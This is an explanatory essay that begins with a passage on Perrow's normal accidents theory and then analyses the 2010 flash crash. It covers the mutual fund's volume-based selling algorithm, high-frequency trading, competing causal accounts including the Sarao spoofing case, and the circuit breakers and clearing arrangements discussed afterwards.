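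A better test would compare designs within one industry, where the hazards are similar. Coupling is easier to measure than complexity. One measure is the time a steam generator takes to boil dry, and by that standard Babcock & Wilcox reactors were about five to fifteen times as tightly coupled as the boiling water reactors Perrow mentioned. For complexity, a researcher could count the components that serve more than one subsystem, or the important quantities that operators have to infer. Perrow cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. The objection is therefore a serious problem for the 1984 chart, but researchers can repair the underlying idea.

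### What "inevitable" predicts

If a reactor has a constant chance *p* of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in *N* reactor-years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This approaches certainty as *N* grows, however small *p* is. At one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 4,000 reactor-years is about 63 percent. At one per 100,000, it is about 4 percent. An accident is eventually inevitable at either rate, but a government would have good reason to treat the two industries differently. A decade without an accident could not disprove the bare claim that one is inevitable.

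Perrow did once make a numerical forecast. In 1981 he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in the history of American nuclear power and expected about 16 more within five years. No American core melted in that time, but the automatic shutdown system failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, and the Davis-Besse plant temporarily lost all its feedwater in 1985. Whether his forecast came true depends on what counts as a near accident, which he had not defined.

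The disasters after 1984 are a less direct test of the theory than many people assumed. In its review of *Normal Accidents* (2000), MIT Technology Review wrote that the poison gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". Perrow himself said none of them was truly a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case. His concession leaves the theory hard to refute. A disaster with unforeseeable interactions would confirm it, a disaster with obvious mistakes would fall outside it, and a long period without either would only show that system accidents are rare.

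The version of the theory worth testing is that, among systems with similar hazards, the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have more system accidents. This could turn out to be false, and it doesn't cover how much harm each accident will do. The book's estimates imply 15 to 30 system accidents a year in American nuclear plants, nearly all of which hurt nobody, since Perrow's definition required only damage to a major part of the plant.

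Bhopal led Perrow to separate accidents from catastrophes more clearly. After the leak killed thousands of people, the US government calculated that 17 releases at American plants in 20 years had similar potential. None became another Bhopal, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest homes was different. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, since so many conditions have to coincide. The record supports this more modest claim much better than his 1981 warning that five or ten years of grace might remain.

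## The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, several unfavourable conditions coincided in American markets within about a quarter of an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC published their full findings on 30 September, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reprints the summary. The staffs described two collapses of liquidity, one in the E-mini and another in individual shares and ETFs. Their times are all Eastern.

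### A nervous day

Investors were already worried that Greece might not repay its debts. The yearly cost of insuring Greek government bonds against default rose that day from about 8.4 to 9.4 percent of the amount insured. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen, and investors moved money into US government bonds. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 percent. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC staffs called the decline up to that point "significant, but not extraordinary".

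Liquidity was also shrinking. Early in the morning, buyers had nearly $6 billion of orders waiting in the E-mini's order book, but by 2:30 they had only $2.65 billion. Any large sale would therefore push the price down further than a few hours earlier. Between 2:00 and 2:30, more than 200 securities on the New York Stock Exchange moved sharply enough to switch from automatic to manual trading for over a second, far more than on a normal day.

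### The sale of 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The staffs did not name the company, but officials identified it to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company said it had feared the European crisis would spread to the United States.

A company with that much to sell can hand the job to an intermediary, enter the orders by hand or use an algorithm that feeds them into the market a few at a time. Waddell & Reed used an algorithm supplied by Barclays Capital and chose the settings itself. Every minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It took no account of price or time, so it would keep selling however far the market fell, and nothing made it spread the sale over the afternoon.

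Tying sales to volume normally helps a large seller avoid moving the price, because the algorithm sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. But this works only if a busy market has plenty of buyers, and heavy volume does not guarantee that.

In the previous 12 months, only two single-day sales in the E-mini had been this large or larger, and the same company had made one of them. That time, it entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms based on price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the whole amount in about 20 minutes.

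### How reselling sped up the algorithm

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts the algorithm sold. The high-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts between them, close to the most they usually accept, and then began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holding by about 2,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the net holding of all the intermediaries together never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the algorithm had to sell.

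The algorithm responded to trading volume, which included contracts that intermediaries passed among themselves. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors trade 10,000 contracts among themselves every minute. High-frequency traders buy everything the algorithm sells, then trade each of those contracts among themselves five more times within the same minute.

| Minute | Traded among investors | Sold by the algorithm | Resold among high-frequency traders | Total volume |
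|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 4,500 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,386 | 6,930 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,648 | 8,240 | 19,888 |

By the third minute the algorithm is selling 83 percent faster than in the first, although investors want to buy no more than before. If *V* is the trading among investors, *s* is what the algorithm sells in one minute and *m* is the number of times each of those contracts changes hands (six in the table), then in the next minute it sells:

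s′ = 0.09 × (V + m × s)

With six trades per contract, the selling levels off at a little under 2,000 contracts a minute. Above about eleven trades per contract, it keeps growing, because each contract sold in one minute leads to the sale of more than one in the next.

*What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, reports that traders exchanged about 74,000 E-mini contracts between 2:30 and 2:35 and about 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45. At 9 percent of volume, the algorithm would have sold about 1,300 contracts a minute in the first period and about 4,500 a minute in the second.

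Reselling caused only part of that increase, because investors were also trading heavily. The staffs separated intermediaries from "fundamental" traders, who want to hold a position for longer. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental buyers bought a net 50,000 or so contracts, ten times as many as in the same 13 minutes on the previous three days. But fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000, including about 35,000 sold by the algorithm.

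The reselling was most extreme between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. In those 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Under the 9 percent rule, that volume could lead to the sale of about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute, twelve times the high-frequency traders' net purchases.

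### From futures to shares

The E-mini fell about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41 through 2:44. Arbitrageurs bought the E-mini and sold SPY or the individual shares in the S&P 500, and SPY also fell about 3 percent.

Fundamental traders had sold about 30,000 more contracts than they had bought, and intermediaries were willing to hold at most 6,000. Arbitrageurs presumably bought most of the other 24,000, worth about $1.3 billion, and sold shares and ETFs of roughly similar value, which carried the selling into the stock market.

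Then, in about 15 seconds, the E-mini lost another 1.7 percent and reached its low for the day, 1,056 points. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's depth. That was enough for little more than one second of trading at the average pace between 2:45 and 2:50. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning depth, but its price had fallen more than 6 percent since 2:41, slightly more than the E-mini's had.

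The staffs thought prices might have been moving so fast that arbitrageurs and fundamental buyers were unable or unwilling to buy enough. Buyers need time to decide whether a low price is a bargain.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a circuit breaker, called stop logic, for cases where one stop-loss order sets off another. It paused trading if the stop-loss orders about to be triggered would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points either way. If the E-mini stood at 1,056, for example, trading would pause before those orders could drive it below 1,050.

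The pause began at 2:45:28 and lasted five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to react, but it was thousands of times longer than some exchanges took to respond to an order. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it did at the beginning of each trading day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied, then rose. The E-mini reached 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53, nearly 6 percent above its low.

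CME Group argued that the pause worked very well and led to the rebound. The E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, which supports this claim, but nobody can know how far it would have fallen otherwise. CME Group also described trading in its stock index futures as "very orderly", which is harder to accept because the market had lost more than 99 percent of its waiting buy orders.

The algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the rest by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed later defended itself by saying that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. The E-mini rallied only in the last six minutes of the 19-minute sale.

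### Why individual shares kept falling

All 30 companies in the Dow reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had stopped falling, starting with Wal-Mart at 2:45:29. Procter & Gamble hit its low at 2:47:15, 36 percent below its price at 2:40. At its lowest, the index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below the previous day's close. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54.

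By then many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy had stopped. Their systems paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, how much the firm had already lost, and whether its computers could handle the flood of orders.

Firms also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some of the trades. Suppose a firm buys a falling share at $20 and sells index futures to protect itself against a further drop. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the futures it has sold, and it loses money when the market recovers. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some firms feared that a "cataclysmic event" had occurred that they had not yet heard about.

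Each firm had good reason to be careful, but so many withdrew at once that sellers had hardly anyone to sell to. Some firms stayed in the market but offered worse prices or smaller quantities. Others went back to trading by hand and, with volume up nearly tenfold, could follow only some of their usual securities. Brokers who normally bought shares directly from small investors began sending most of those investors' sell orders to the public exchanges, where the orders competed for the few remaining bids.

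Stop-loss orders added to the selling, as each sale pushed the price down and triggered more of these orders. The E-mini had a circuit breaker to stop this kind of chain reaction, but shares had none that covered every venue. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, other venues kept trading the stock, and less than two minutes later shares sold for a cent each.

CME Group suggested that such mismatched rules might explain much of what happened in the stock market. They may have hurt Accenture, but about 83 percent of the securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades did not trade on the New York exchange, so its slowdowns could not have affected them directly.

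Exchanges cancelled trades in 227 of the 838 ETFs, or 27 percent, but in only about 1.4 percent of other securities. The preliminary report gave several possible reasons. Firms that usually kept an ETF's price close to the value of the shares in its basket may have been unable to protect themselves against losses while the prices of those shares were moving so wildly. Small investors' stop-loss orders on ETFs may also have contributed. In addition, Nasdaq had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, which listed almost all ETFs, at 2:37 under the rule on slow replies. Brokers could still send orders there directly, so this may have made little difference.

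### Trades at a cent and at $100,000

When real bids ran out, the only buy orders left in some books were stub quotes. An investor who owned 200 shares worth $40 each might have placed a stop-loss order at $36, expecting to receive about $7,200 if the price fell that far. If the next bid in the book was a stub quote of one cent, the investor would have received $2.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares for more than $56 billion, and over 98 percent of those shares changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But sellers sold about 3.6 million shares at losses of more than 90 percent, for a total of $557,516, or about 16 cents a share. Market makers had also posted stub quotes to sell, and when no real offers were left, a few orders to buy "at the market" went through at up to $100,000 a share.

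The staffs found that many of the trades at extreme prices began as orders from small investors. Short sales, in which the seller does not yet own the shares, made up about 70 percent of the sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. These percentages do not show who wanted to sell, because short sales can come from speculators or from brokers who sell on an exchange first and then buy the shares from a customer.

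BATS handled about 17 percent of all trades in those 20 minutes but only 5 percent of the ones later cancelled. The staffs thought this might be because BATS did not renew stub quotes once orders had used them up.

As people finished checking their data, they returned to the market, and by about 3:00 most securities were back at normal prices. The Dow closed 3.2 percent down on the day. That evening the exchanges met with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and agreed, as some firms had feared, to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 level. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, involving shares worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices.

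Sixty percent was an unusually high threshold for cancelling trades. When a mistake affects only one or a few securities, exchanges typically cancel trades that are 10 to 20 percent away from the normal price. On 6 May they let about 87,000 trades stand at losses of 10 to 60 percent, more than four times as many as they cancelled. None of the cancelled trades was in a Dow company, so an investor who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 had to accept about $22 a share less than the price seven minutes earlier.

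## The dispute over what caused the flash crash

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC described several causes but emphasized one company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts. The company sold into a nervous market with few buy orders, following a rule that ignored the price. CFTC commissioner Chilton said there was "no one culprit", though he also said the markets "went into shock" at that sale. Over the next nine years, traders, economists and prosecutors proposed other causes.

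### The official account and the exchange's reply

The staffs could show that the sale was very large and came just before the collapse, but not that prices would have held without it. Heavy selling alone does not explain the fall, because fundamental sellers sold even more after prices began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues put that later selling at more than 110,000 contracts in 23 minutes in a 2011 draft of their study. Prices still rose because fundamental buyers bought just as many.

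CME Group responded to the official report the day after it came out. It said the sale was a legitimate hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. The sale made up 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, less than 9 percent of trading while it ran, and less than 5 percent in the three and a half minutes before the low.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because total volume includes every contract that intermediaries passed back and forth, which makes any investor's sale seem small. A better comparison is between the algorithm's sales and the gap between fundamental sellers' sales and fundamental buyers' purchases during the fall, which was slightly smaller. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the algorithm, fundamental buyers would have bought slightly more than fundamental sellers sold. But others might have behaved differently, since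 some of the buyers came because prices were falling and some of the sellers were probably reacting to the fall.

The exchange was right that the hedge was lawful, but a lawful trade can still cause a crash. It also argued that other traders did not know the order's total size, but that may have made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested in 2011 that some buyers were slow to appear because they could not tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad economic news. If these buyers had known that one company was selling a fixed amount, they might have bought sooner.

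### What the trading records showed

Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who traded. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and they used its confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side of each trade. The official report drew partly on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent evidence.

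They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded regularly, ended each day with a small position relative to its volume, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, market makers. Because the sorting used only those three days, an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

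High-frequency traders never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. This fits a theory in which intermediaries hold little because holding more is costly and risky. When a sale exceeds what they will take, the price must fall far enough to attract other buyers. The sale on 6 May was many times larger than their limit. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders could have neither caused nor prevented the fall "without dramatically altering their trading strategies".

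Kirilenko and colleagues changed the emphasis of their conclusions about high-frequency traders. In their 2011 summary, they wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but that the traders' responses "exacerbated market volatility". By 2017, when the study appeared in the Journal of Finance, they had dropped that phrase and reported that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

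The two statements are compatible, and the 2011 draft had already reported the unchanged pattern. High-frequency traders habitually sell what they have bought within seconds or minutes. On a normal day, plenty of others are ready to buy. On 6 May, the high-frequency traders were competing with the mutual fund's algorithm for the few bids left, so the same habit pushed prices down further.

High-frequency traders also tend to trade just before prices change. From 3 to 5 May, they made about 34 percent of the sales that took an existing bid. They sold 55 percent of the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell, and 15 percent of the first 100 at the new price. They were taking the last good bids before slower traders could withdraw them. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

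Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether trading behavior changed during the fall by relating each group's purchases and sales in every second to price changes in that second and the 20 before it. The relationship shifted significantly for market makers, but not for high-frequency traders. However, they had only about 800 seconds of data from the fall, so the test could have missed a real change. Cancelled bids are central to any account of vanishing liquidity, but the researchers had no record of orders that never traded, so a firm that quietly cancelled its bids would leave little trace in their data.

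### "Toxic" order flow

In October 2010, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed a reason intermediaries might withdraw. A market maker earns a little on each purchase and resale, but loses money when most customers want to trade in the same direction, particularly if they know something the market maker does not. The researchers called such orders "toxic" and devised a measure of them called VPIN.

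It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, so a bucket fills quickly in a busy market. If *V* is the size of a bucket, *B* is the volume that buyers started by accepting an offer, and *S* is the volume that sellers started by accepting a bid, then:

VPIN = average of |B − S| / V over the most recent buckets

If sellers start 26,000 of the contracts in a bucket of 40,000 and buyers start the other 14,000, the difference is 12,000, and the bucket contributes 12,000 / 40,000, or 0.3. A persistently high value means that market makers are taking on lopsided positions and have reason to stop.

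According to LeCompte's *Measuring and Interpreting Market Information Pulse*, the researchers calculated the measure for futures trading from January 2008 to August 2010. They found some of the highest readings in recent history an hour before the crash, strategy+business reported. López de Prado, who then ran high-frequency futures trading at the investment firm Tudor, told the press that the measure could have given two hours' warning. Two critics, Andersen and Bondarenko, quoted him in the slides for their talk *VPIN Under Ideal Trade Classification*.

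In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash. It predicted short-run volatility poorly, and its limited success came mostly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues replied in a 2012 comment that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate".

Much of the dispute concerned how to tell whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Easley and colleagues inferred this from price movements to calculate their measure of order imbalance. When Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated the measure with data that identified the side exactly, they got the opposite results. This weakens the case for the measure, which should work better with more accurate data. Even if the measure did peak before the crash, that would mean little unless similar peaks were rare on days without a crash. The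 measure could at most show that market makers had reason to leave, not why orders had become so one-sided.

### Late quotes and broken arbitrage

Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed delayed quotes from the New York Stock Exchange. It argued that overloaded systems had sent the quotes to other traders late, with time stamps that made them look current. Sellers would then have sent orders to New York for bids that no longer existed. This might help to explain the chaos in individual shares, but not why the E-mini, which traded only in Chicago, fell first.

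Nanex also argued that the mutual fund's algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it had not pushed the price down by taking bids. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund company's trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders.

In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying futures and selling shares. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argued mainly that the crash worsened when arbitrageurs stopped doing this. Arbitrage normally lets a large seller in Chicago reach buyers in other markets. Without it, the seller depends on buyers in Chicago alone.

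The timing allows both accounts to be true. Menkveld and Yueshen put the breakdown at about 2:44:27, after the E-mini and SPY had fallen together for several minutes and shortly before the E-mini's final plunge. They also found, according to INSEAD Knowledge, that the shares whose prices first differed between venues were the first to crash. But a fast-moving price can drive arbitrageurs away, so the breakdown may have been partly a result of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen called their evidence "suggestive".

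A more detailed study, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), suggests that the arbitrageurs could still follow the market. It used the full visible order book, recorded to the millisecond, to measure how quickly orders for SPY on Nasdaq, whose computers were in New Jersey, responded to E-mini price changes in Chicago. Orders kept responding within seven or eight milliseconds, about twice the time light needs for the trip, right up to the five-second pause. After the pause the response disappeared until about 2:55.

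For roughly three minutes during the recovery, SPY traded above the E-mini, at times by five index points or more. Aldrich and colleagues suspected that few firms could exploit the gap. Arbitrageurs had bought futures and sold shares during the fall, and they could not close these positions without the usual back-and-forth movement in prices. These positions may have brought many of them to the limits set by the clearing firms that guaranteed their trades, leaving them unable to do more arbitrage.

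### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in west London. The US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least twelve days and had contributed to the flash crash.

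According to the charges, Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders at once, a practice called layering. It commonly placed 600 contracts at each of the fourth- to seventh-lowest asking prices, 2,400 in all. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that buyers would seldom reach them. Other traders would see what looked like many sellers and lower their own prices. Sarao could sell fewer contracts before the price dropped, buy them back at a lower price, and cancel the large orders.

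The CFTC alleged that Navinder Sarao's orders on 6 May put $170 million to more than $200 million of "persistent downward pressure" on the price. For a time they made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book and nearly equalled the whole buy side. Prosecutors said he made more than $850,000 that day.

The timing counts against the theory that Navinder Sarao caused the crash. The CFTC claimed that the price usually rebounded when he switched off his trading program. But by the government's own account, he switched it off at about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May, and the steepest fall began a minute later. Prosecutors could answer that his false orders had already frightened buyers away.

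Sarao was extradited to the United States and pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time, mainly because he had helped them with other cases. Neither the plea nor the light sentence settles whether he caused the crash, because spoofing is a crime regardless of its effect on the market.

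The question could still have affected his punishment. American sentencing guidelines count the financial harm an offender could reasonably have foreseen. Aldrich and colleagues argued that nobody could have foreseen a crash from this kind of spoofing, especially since he had allegedly done it on many days when nothing comparable happened.

### Testing the spoofing theory

On the afternoon of 6 May, sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders, as the charges described, but only at prices some way from the best ones. Orders at the four nearest price levels were fairly balanced. Several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances but no crash.

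Aldrich and colleagues then asked whether such imbalances predict price changes. They took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and estimated:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ × d(t − 1) + error

Here *r* is the percentage change in the E-mini's price over five seconds, and *d* is the number of contracts offered for sale minus the number buyers had bid for, measured five seconds earlier. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual price levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, and the E-mini had fallen about 500 basis points before the pause. With the index at 1,100, the estimated effect is about 0.0015 points, while the smallest possible price change was 0.25 points.

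His orders stood for much longer than five seconds. But even if the effect repeated every five seconds for two hours, it would add up to only about 0.2 percent. A second model, which allowed prices, trades and orders to influence one another, also gave tiny effects. The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had found a statistically significant effect across the whole order book. Aldrich and colleagues' estimate was not significant, but it was similar in size, so even Hendershott's result offers little support for a 5 percent fall.

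Aldrich and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash. But their estimates describe average effects, mostly on days when buyers were plentiful. If some trading programs watched for imbalances deep in the order book and withdrew because of them, the spoofing could have done more harm on 6 May than on any ordinary day. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that nobody can rule this out afterwards.

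Aldrich and colleagues favoured the official account and built a simulation to show how it could work. Two fast traders share a market with a third participant that stands for everyone else and places orders at random. When the price drops by two steps in a row, a fast trader sells to all the best bids and posts new quotes lower down. Each run covers about 17 minutes of trading, and a move of more than 5 percent in a minute, up or down, counts as a crash. To represent the mutual fund's sale, they tilted the third participant's orders towards selling.

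| Share of turns taken by everyone else | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In the model, crashes become more common as ordinary traders leave, and extra selling makes them more common still. But the model exaggerates the danger. A trading day contains about 23 periods of 17 minutes, so even an 11 percent chance of a crash in each would mean two or three crashes a day. The model shows that fast traders following simple rules can turn a small fall into a crash without any news, but not how likely that was on 6 May.

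### The delayed prices

Aldrich and colleagues found an anomaly in the data that did not fit any of the existing accounts. Dark pools and brokers who match trades in-house must report those trades to a public feed that combines prices from all venues. Such trades made up about 18 percent of SPY's volume that day. Under the 2010 rules, dark pools and brokers had 90 seconds to report a trade before it had to be labeled late.

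From 2:42:46, shortly after the steep fall began, some of these reports started to arrive late and without a label. The delay grew steadily to 90 seconds by 2:46:18, when the labels appeared. Until then, the feed jumped back and forth between current prices and higher ones up to 90 seconds old. SPY's reported price varied by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times on 6 May, and at most once on each of the other 33 days in the sample.

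A trading firm that saw such jumps might well have doubted its data and stopped trading. Aldrich and colleagues also suggested that the recovery began when the delayed reports paused, about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed. If so, the exchange's five-second halt deserves less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. But the timing counts against this idea, at least for the E-mini, because Kirilenko and colleagues date the start of its rapid climb to 2:45:38, five seconds after trading resumed and about ten seconds before the reports paused.

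The delays may have been only a symptom, with brokers falling behind because trading was so heavy. To find out, researchers would need to know which firms' programs used the public feed. The fastest firms mostly traded on prices they got directly from each exchange, though some checked these against the public feed. Aldrich and colleagues called their observations "preliminary and tenuous".

### Why nobody can rerun 6 May

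Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Nobody can test for one here by repeating the afternoon without the mutual fund's sale, then without Sarao, then without the delayed prices. The firms' programs are secret, the people who traded by hand cannot make the same decisions afresh, and several possible causes overlapped in the same few minutes.

Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the flash crash with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of electronic messages. Investors were also anxious that day and trading was about as heavy, but it stayed orderly and arbitrage kept working. Anxious investors and heavy trading are therefore not enough to cause a flash crash. One comparison cannot show which of the other differences between the two days mattered.

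The trading records show that investors were trying to sell far more than intermediaries would hold, and that buyers willing to keep the contracts came too late to prevent the fall. They also make the mutual fund's sale a much more plausible trigger than Sarao's orders. No one knows whether the crash would have happened if the company had spread its sale over five hours, as it had before, or whether another seller would have set off a similar fall that afternoon.

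## How far the flash crash could have spread, and the safeguards added since

The Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, but down 3.2 percent when the New York Stock Exchange closed at 4:00 p.m. Investors in Asia and Europe therefore reacted to a market that had already recovered most of its loss.

### If the fall had come just before the close

*The Global Financial Markets*, a review for the British government, argues that this was luck. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, wrote it with Linda Northrop, who works on large software systems at Carnegie Mellon University. In its worst case, the same plunge comes in the last 15 minutes of the trading day, and the market closes before prices can rebound. Nobody can explain the fall, and investors already fear a Greek default. Traders in Tokyo see New York's biggest one-day drop ever and sell.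 When European markets open a few hours later, traders there see both falls and sell too.

Chilton, the CFTC commissioner, had worried about a morning crash instead. In a lecture that Cliff and Northrop quote, he said that with European markets open it "could have instigated a global economic event". Cliff and Northrop's own scenario is more worrying, because after a morning crash European traders would also have seen the recovery.

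Parts of the scenario are plausible. The disturbance reached other markets on 6 May, when the Chicago exchange's automatic pause also stopped trading in yen and pound futures. In October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell about 20 percent in a day, foreign markets dropped steeply overnight.

But the scenario requires prices to stay wrong for the four hours between New York's close and Tokyo's opening. E-mini contracts traded through much of the evening and night, so prices could have rebounded there first. In 1987, New York rose at its next opening despite the falls abroad, after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to support the financial system. A bad day for markets around the world on 7 May seems quite possible, but much more would have had to go wrong to cause a collapse that "dwarfed any previous stock-market crash", as Cliff and Northrop put it.

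### Whether any firm came close to default

A late crash would also have changed how much money trading firms owed that night. In futures trading, a clearing house acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. At the end of each trading day, it sets a price for each contract, collects cash from members whose positions have lost money, and pays members whose positions have gained. If a losing member cannot pay, the clearing house still owes the members whose positions gained.

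The CFTC and SEC staffs found no sign of this kind of trouble in 2010. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house collected and paid out about $4.1 billion on time across all its contracts. The clearing agencies for shares and options demanded substantially more collateral on Friday morning and received it on time. Some processing ran late on Thursday, mainly because exchanges had cancelled so many trades.

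That is good evidence that no clearing member came near default. But it covers only the firms that pay the clearing houses directly, so a customer could still have been ruined while its broker paid. The calculation also used prices from after the rebound. Judging by the Dow, losses on share-index futures would have been nearly three times as large at the day's low.

The strain was much greater in October 1987. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson 2007), a Federal Reserve study, reports that the Chicago clearing house demanded about ten times as much cash as usual. These demands exceeded the lending limits of the four banks that handled its payments. The clearing house also collected from losing positions before it paid out on winning ones, so a firm could run short of cash even if it had lost nothing overall.

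The next day, a computer fault delayed transfers between New York and Chicago for two and a half hours. Two members of the clearing house had not been paid by noon, and false rumours that it was insolvent kept some traders away. Federal Reserve officials telephoned the big New York banks to keep them lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms, normally $200 million to $400 million, rose to $1.4 billion. According to Money and Banking's *Black Monday 30 Years After* (2017), the bank Continental Illinois put several hundred million dollars into its affiliate First Options, the largest options clearing firm, to keep it from failing.

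The clearing houses survived that drop with the Federal Reserve's help. A 9 percent closing loss in 2010 would have been less than half as large, so they would probably have survived even if the crash had come just before the close.

### What stopped the fall

Regulators set up the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee within days of the crash. Its eight members included the economists Robert Engle and Joseph Stiglitz, and Maureen O'Hara, one of the inventors of VPIN. The committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) credited the five-second pause in the E-mini with letting buyers enter orders, which led to an immediate rebound.

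The order book had been close to empty. In the half second before the pause, traders sold 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. The pause would have run for another five seconds if the new orders had not allowed a trade within six points of the last one. As soon as trading resumed, 1,753 contracts changed hands at 1,056.75.

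But the pause did not immediately bring back the usual intermediaries. The gap between bids and offers did not return to normal until 2:50:40. Several of the most active traders told the CFTC and SEC staffs that they had stopped trading within seconds of the pause's start and returned only later, so other traders must have done much of the early buying.

Kirilenko and colleagues' account suggests that the price may have recovered because investors who wanted to keep the contracts came in once it had fallen far enough. The records of the largest accounts complicate this slightly, because large buyers were about as active while the price fell as while it rose. Between 2:30 and 2:45, the ten biggest net buyers bought about 51,500 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:46 and 3:00, the ten biggest bought about 49,200 more than they sold. But because every contract sold is also bought, these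 totals cannot show whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry, which is what moves the price.

Aldrich and colleagues instead link the market's turnaround to the break in the delayed price reports. If so, the pause may have helped only by accident, because it gave brokers time to catch up. They also accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

The first two explanations are compatible, since a pause helps only if it gives buyers time to arrive. The third still depends on which firms used the public feed. The exchange's system had paused trading in share-index futures 28 times from 2007 to 2009. Checking how often prices turned after those pauses would be a better test than going over the same few seconds again.

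The committee recommended that futures exchanges consider a second, longer pause if the first five-second pause does not attract enough orders. Many trading programs had shut down until senior staff could review and restart them, which takes far longer than five seconds.

### Rules for individual shares

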